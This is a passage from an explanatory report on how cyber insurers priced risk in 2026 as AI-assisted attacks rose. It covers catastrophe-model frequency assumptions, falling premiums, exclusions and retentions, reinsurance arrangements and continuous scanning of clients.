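Suppose 30% of the 12,000 clients depend on one cloud provider, and a long outage would cost the insurer $50,000 for each of them. The total would be $180 million, or three years of premiums. The insurer can count those clients and get some idea of the cost from shorter outages, but the frequency is mostly guesswork. A catastrophe model is therefore much more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its frequency. One such outage every 50 years adds $300 a year to the expected cost of each policy, and one every 25 years adds $600.

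CyberCube reviewed its assumptions in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Its catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode for times when attacks become easier to launch or attackers are less worried about causing visible disruption. CyberCube thought both might now be true. An insurer can compare the modeled losses on its policies with and without this mode, but it still has to decide which version describes next year.

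CyberCube also used its current model to estimate the chances that a year's loss ratio will come out well above plan. The last column shows how much claims costs would have to rise for that to happen if the planned loss ratio was 60%.

| Rise above planned loss ratio | Chance | Rise in claims costs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 17% |
| 20 points | 10% | 33% |
| 30 points | Low single digits | 50% |

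The 30-point rise is the one in the worked example, where frequency is 50% higher for the whole policy year. A 30% chance of that happening is roughly ten times CyberCube's estimate. CyberCube added that falling prices could make all three outcomes more likely, since its figures cover only changes in frequency and severity.

CyberCube doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers, and past data offer little support for them. The claims data that US insurers file with state regulators go back at least to 2017. That gives eight year-to-year changes up to 2025, including one rise of about 30 points, in 2019. The implied rate is 12.5% a year, with a 90% interval from under 1% to 47%. Individual insurers' results provide more data. In 2025 the loss ratios of large US groups ranged from under 4% at Starr to 88% at Berkshire Hathaway. But this range mostly shows how much insurers differ in an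 ordinary year, and the concern is about conditions changing for all of them at once.

So figures like these have to rest mainly on simulation and expert opinion. They are still useful, because an insurer needs some number to decide how much capital to hold, and others can challenge a published one. The autumn 2026 surge is a good reason to raise them, though it may not push 2026 results far above plan. If claims doubled for only the last quarter of a policy's term, a planned loss ratio of 60% would become 75%. But a policy sold in October would face the doubled claim rate for its full term.

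Actuarial bodies gave insurers little guidance on how far to adjust their estimates. The American Academy of Actuaries wrote in its April 2026 update that standard pricing models work less well for cyber, even for insurers with years of data, because the exposure keeps changing. It suggested adding outside information, such as security scans and intelligence about attackers, but did not mention AI. Weiss was more direct in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, an article in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, writing that actuaries "may consider revisiting frequency assumptions", including those in catastrophe models, particularly where many clients depend on one supplier. This is Weiss's own suggestion rather than a professional standard, and it includes no figure or method. Weiss also noted disagreement about whether Mythos was a true step change.

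### Why prices kept falling

Cyber insurance prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then began to fall in 2023. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Marsh's global index fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, its 13th decline in a row. US prices were flat. In early October, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) observed that warnings from the head of JPMorgan had not yet affected what insurers charged.

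Competition and spare capital probably explain most of the fall in prices. New insurers had entered the market, and reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, was cheap. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, from mid-2026, attributes the fall to abundant capacity and intense competition. A Marsh broker told Dyson (2026) that price cuts in Britain averaged 7% and reached 19% for companies with revenue of £1 billion to £5 billion.

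An insurer that expected more attacks could do little about it alone. If it charged $5,750 while a rival charged $5,000, it would lose clients, and the ones who stayed might be those who knew their defences were weak. The market price therefore tends to reflect the expectations of the most optimistic insurers with spare capital.

Claims gave insurers little reason to stop cutting prices. Insurers and brokers told Dyson in mid-2026 that claims were manageable and prices were still sufficient. The US loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, the highest since the pandemic's ransomware wave, but a price cut of about 8% with no change in claims costs would produce the same rise. Hinton reports that the number of US claims grew by 20% in 2025 while the number of policies grew by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. That fall is hard to interpret because most of the new policies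 were small amounts of cyber cover added to other business insurance.

Some insurers were already seeing more claims. At Travelers, fraud and business email compromise claims became 57% more frequent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and they make up about half of its cyber claims (Hemenway, 2026, *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses*). If its other cyber claims stayed level, total frequency rose by about 22%.

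Insurers also had some grounds to doubt the warnings. An executive at the insurer Markel told Dyson that the mass claims people feared from AI agents had not really appeared yet. The rating agency Moody's did not expect fully autonomous, self-adapting malware for another three to five years, according to *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026). Doubt and competition both lead to low prices, so they are hard to tell apart. But an insurer that privately expected far more attacks would presumably have tried to sell less cover at those prices. Some withdrew from the riskiest business, but many competed hard for new clients and broadened their coverage, so doubt probably played a part.

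### What prices did after October

Marsh's and S&P's latest price figures end in September, so it is too early to say how the surge affected prices. Claims have already jumped sharply at Japan's biggest property insurers, according to *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026). Even so, S&P's December outlook is mild. *Cyber Insurance Prices Stabilize (for the Most Part)* (Howard, 2026) reports that S&P expects pressure on prices to continue in 2027, with some potential for US increases in the second half of the year. In Europe, prices were still falling steeply.

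A delay of that length would not be unusual, because cyber insurance prices mostly follow losses that insurers have already paid. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for more than a month, but high-profile attacks that year did not push prices up, partly because some victims had little or no insurance. US price increases were still getting steeper two years after loss ratios jumped in 2019. Marsh measured a 96% rise in the third quarter of 2021, up from 56% in the second, according to Insurance Insider US's *Marsh US pricing index rises by 14% in Q3*.

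Flat or falling prices are therefore weak evidence that insurers expect attack frequency to stay level, and even weaker evidence that it will actually do so. A price rise in 2027 would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from larger claims or from investors withdrawing capital.

Catastrophe bonds are little help in estimating how often cyberattacks will happen. Investors who buy one earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, so its price reflects how likely they think the disaster is. But the market for cyber catastrophe bonds is tiny. By mid-July, S&P Global Ratings had counted only one new deal in 2026, a $35 million bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re that covers major cloud outages. Investors mainly want to cover rare, extreme events, so the prices of these bonds provide almost no information about how often everyday attacks happen.

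### Exclusions, limits and reinsurance

An insurer that can't raise its price can try to cover less. Excluding attacks that use AI is the most obvious way, but it would be very hard to apply. In *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026), the head of cyber at the insurer HSB argues that investigators can seldom prove whether an attacker used AI, and that if nearly every attacker does, the exclusion would leave clients with almost no cover. Exclusions work better for a type of loss that both insurer and client can recognise. For instance, many cyber policies already exclude or sharply limit fraud in which criminals trick staff into sending them money.

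A limit caps what the insurer pays, and a retention is the part of each loss that the client pays first. If the insurer in the worked example adds a $50,000 retention and every claim exceeds that amount, its average cost per claim falls to $100,000. Even with claims 50% more frequent, the expected claims cost then returns to $3,000 per policy, but the client bears the extra risk.

Early cyber policies had low limits and high retentions, and the American Academy of Actuaries expects that insurers could return to stricter terms after heavy losses. In 2026, however, competition was pushing them to loosen terms. After the Jaguar Land Rover attack, some insurers began offering small suppliers cover for business lost when a large customer shuts down. S&P Global Ratings warns that the broader trend of covering failures at other companies increases the risk of many claims from one event.

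Reinsurance spreads the loss further. Cyber insurers passed about 44% of their premiums to reinsurers in 2024, according to *Pressures for cyber re/insurers in mature markets* (Jain, 2025). The most common arrangement is a quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and claims. With a 44% quota share, and ignoring commissions, the $1,000 loss per policy in the example would cost the insurer $560. Its loss ratio would still be 90%, as would the reinsurer's, because they share the same mispriced policies.

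Stop-loss reinsurance protects better against a change in frequency. The reinsurer covers a year's claims above a set level, such as 75% of premiums, so the insurer's loss ratio would stop at 75% instead of reaching 90%. But the reinsurer needs its own estimate of the frequency λ to price this cover. If it used the old frequency, it would expect to pay only in unusually bad years but would actually pay in most years.

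### Watching clients all year

Insurers have traditionally judged a client's security from a questionnaire at each renewal. The answers go out of date as attackers change their methods, and so do the questions, according to *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (Sanjose, 2026). Many insurers now scan their clients' systems from the internet for exposed machines and old software, much as an attacker would. Some also use sensors inside the client's network. Tom Draper of Coalition told Dyson that if attackers are using advanced scanning, insurers need to do the same when choosing whom to insure.

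Monitoring can reduce losses before a policy comes up for renewal. When the PHP flaws appeared in October, an insurer with a current list of its clients' software could have warned the exposed clients that day. If such warnings prevented a third of claims, they would fully offset a 50% rise in claim frequency.

But clients still have to act on the warnings, and many are slow to do so. Hinton cites Verizon figures showing that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. External scans also miss weaknesses deeper in a network. The American Academy of Actuaries says there is still limited data linking a company's security to its chance of an incident.

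Scanning is also better for comparing clients than for setting the overall price. A scan may show that one company is twice as likely as another to suffer a break-in, but an insurer that charges them $10,000 and $5,000 could still be undercharging both. To find out, the insurer needs to know how often an average client suffers an attack, and it usually gets that figure from past claims.
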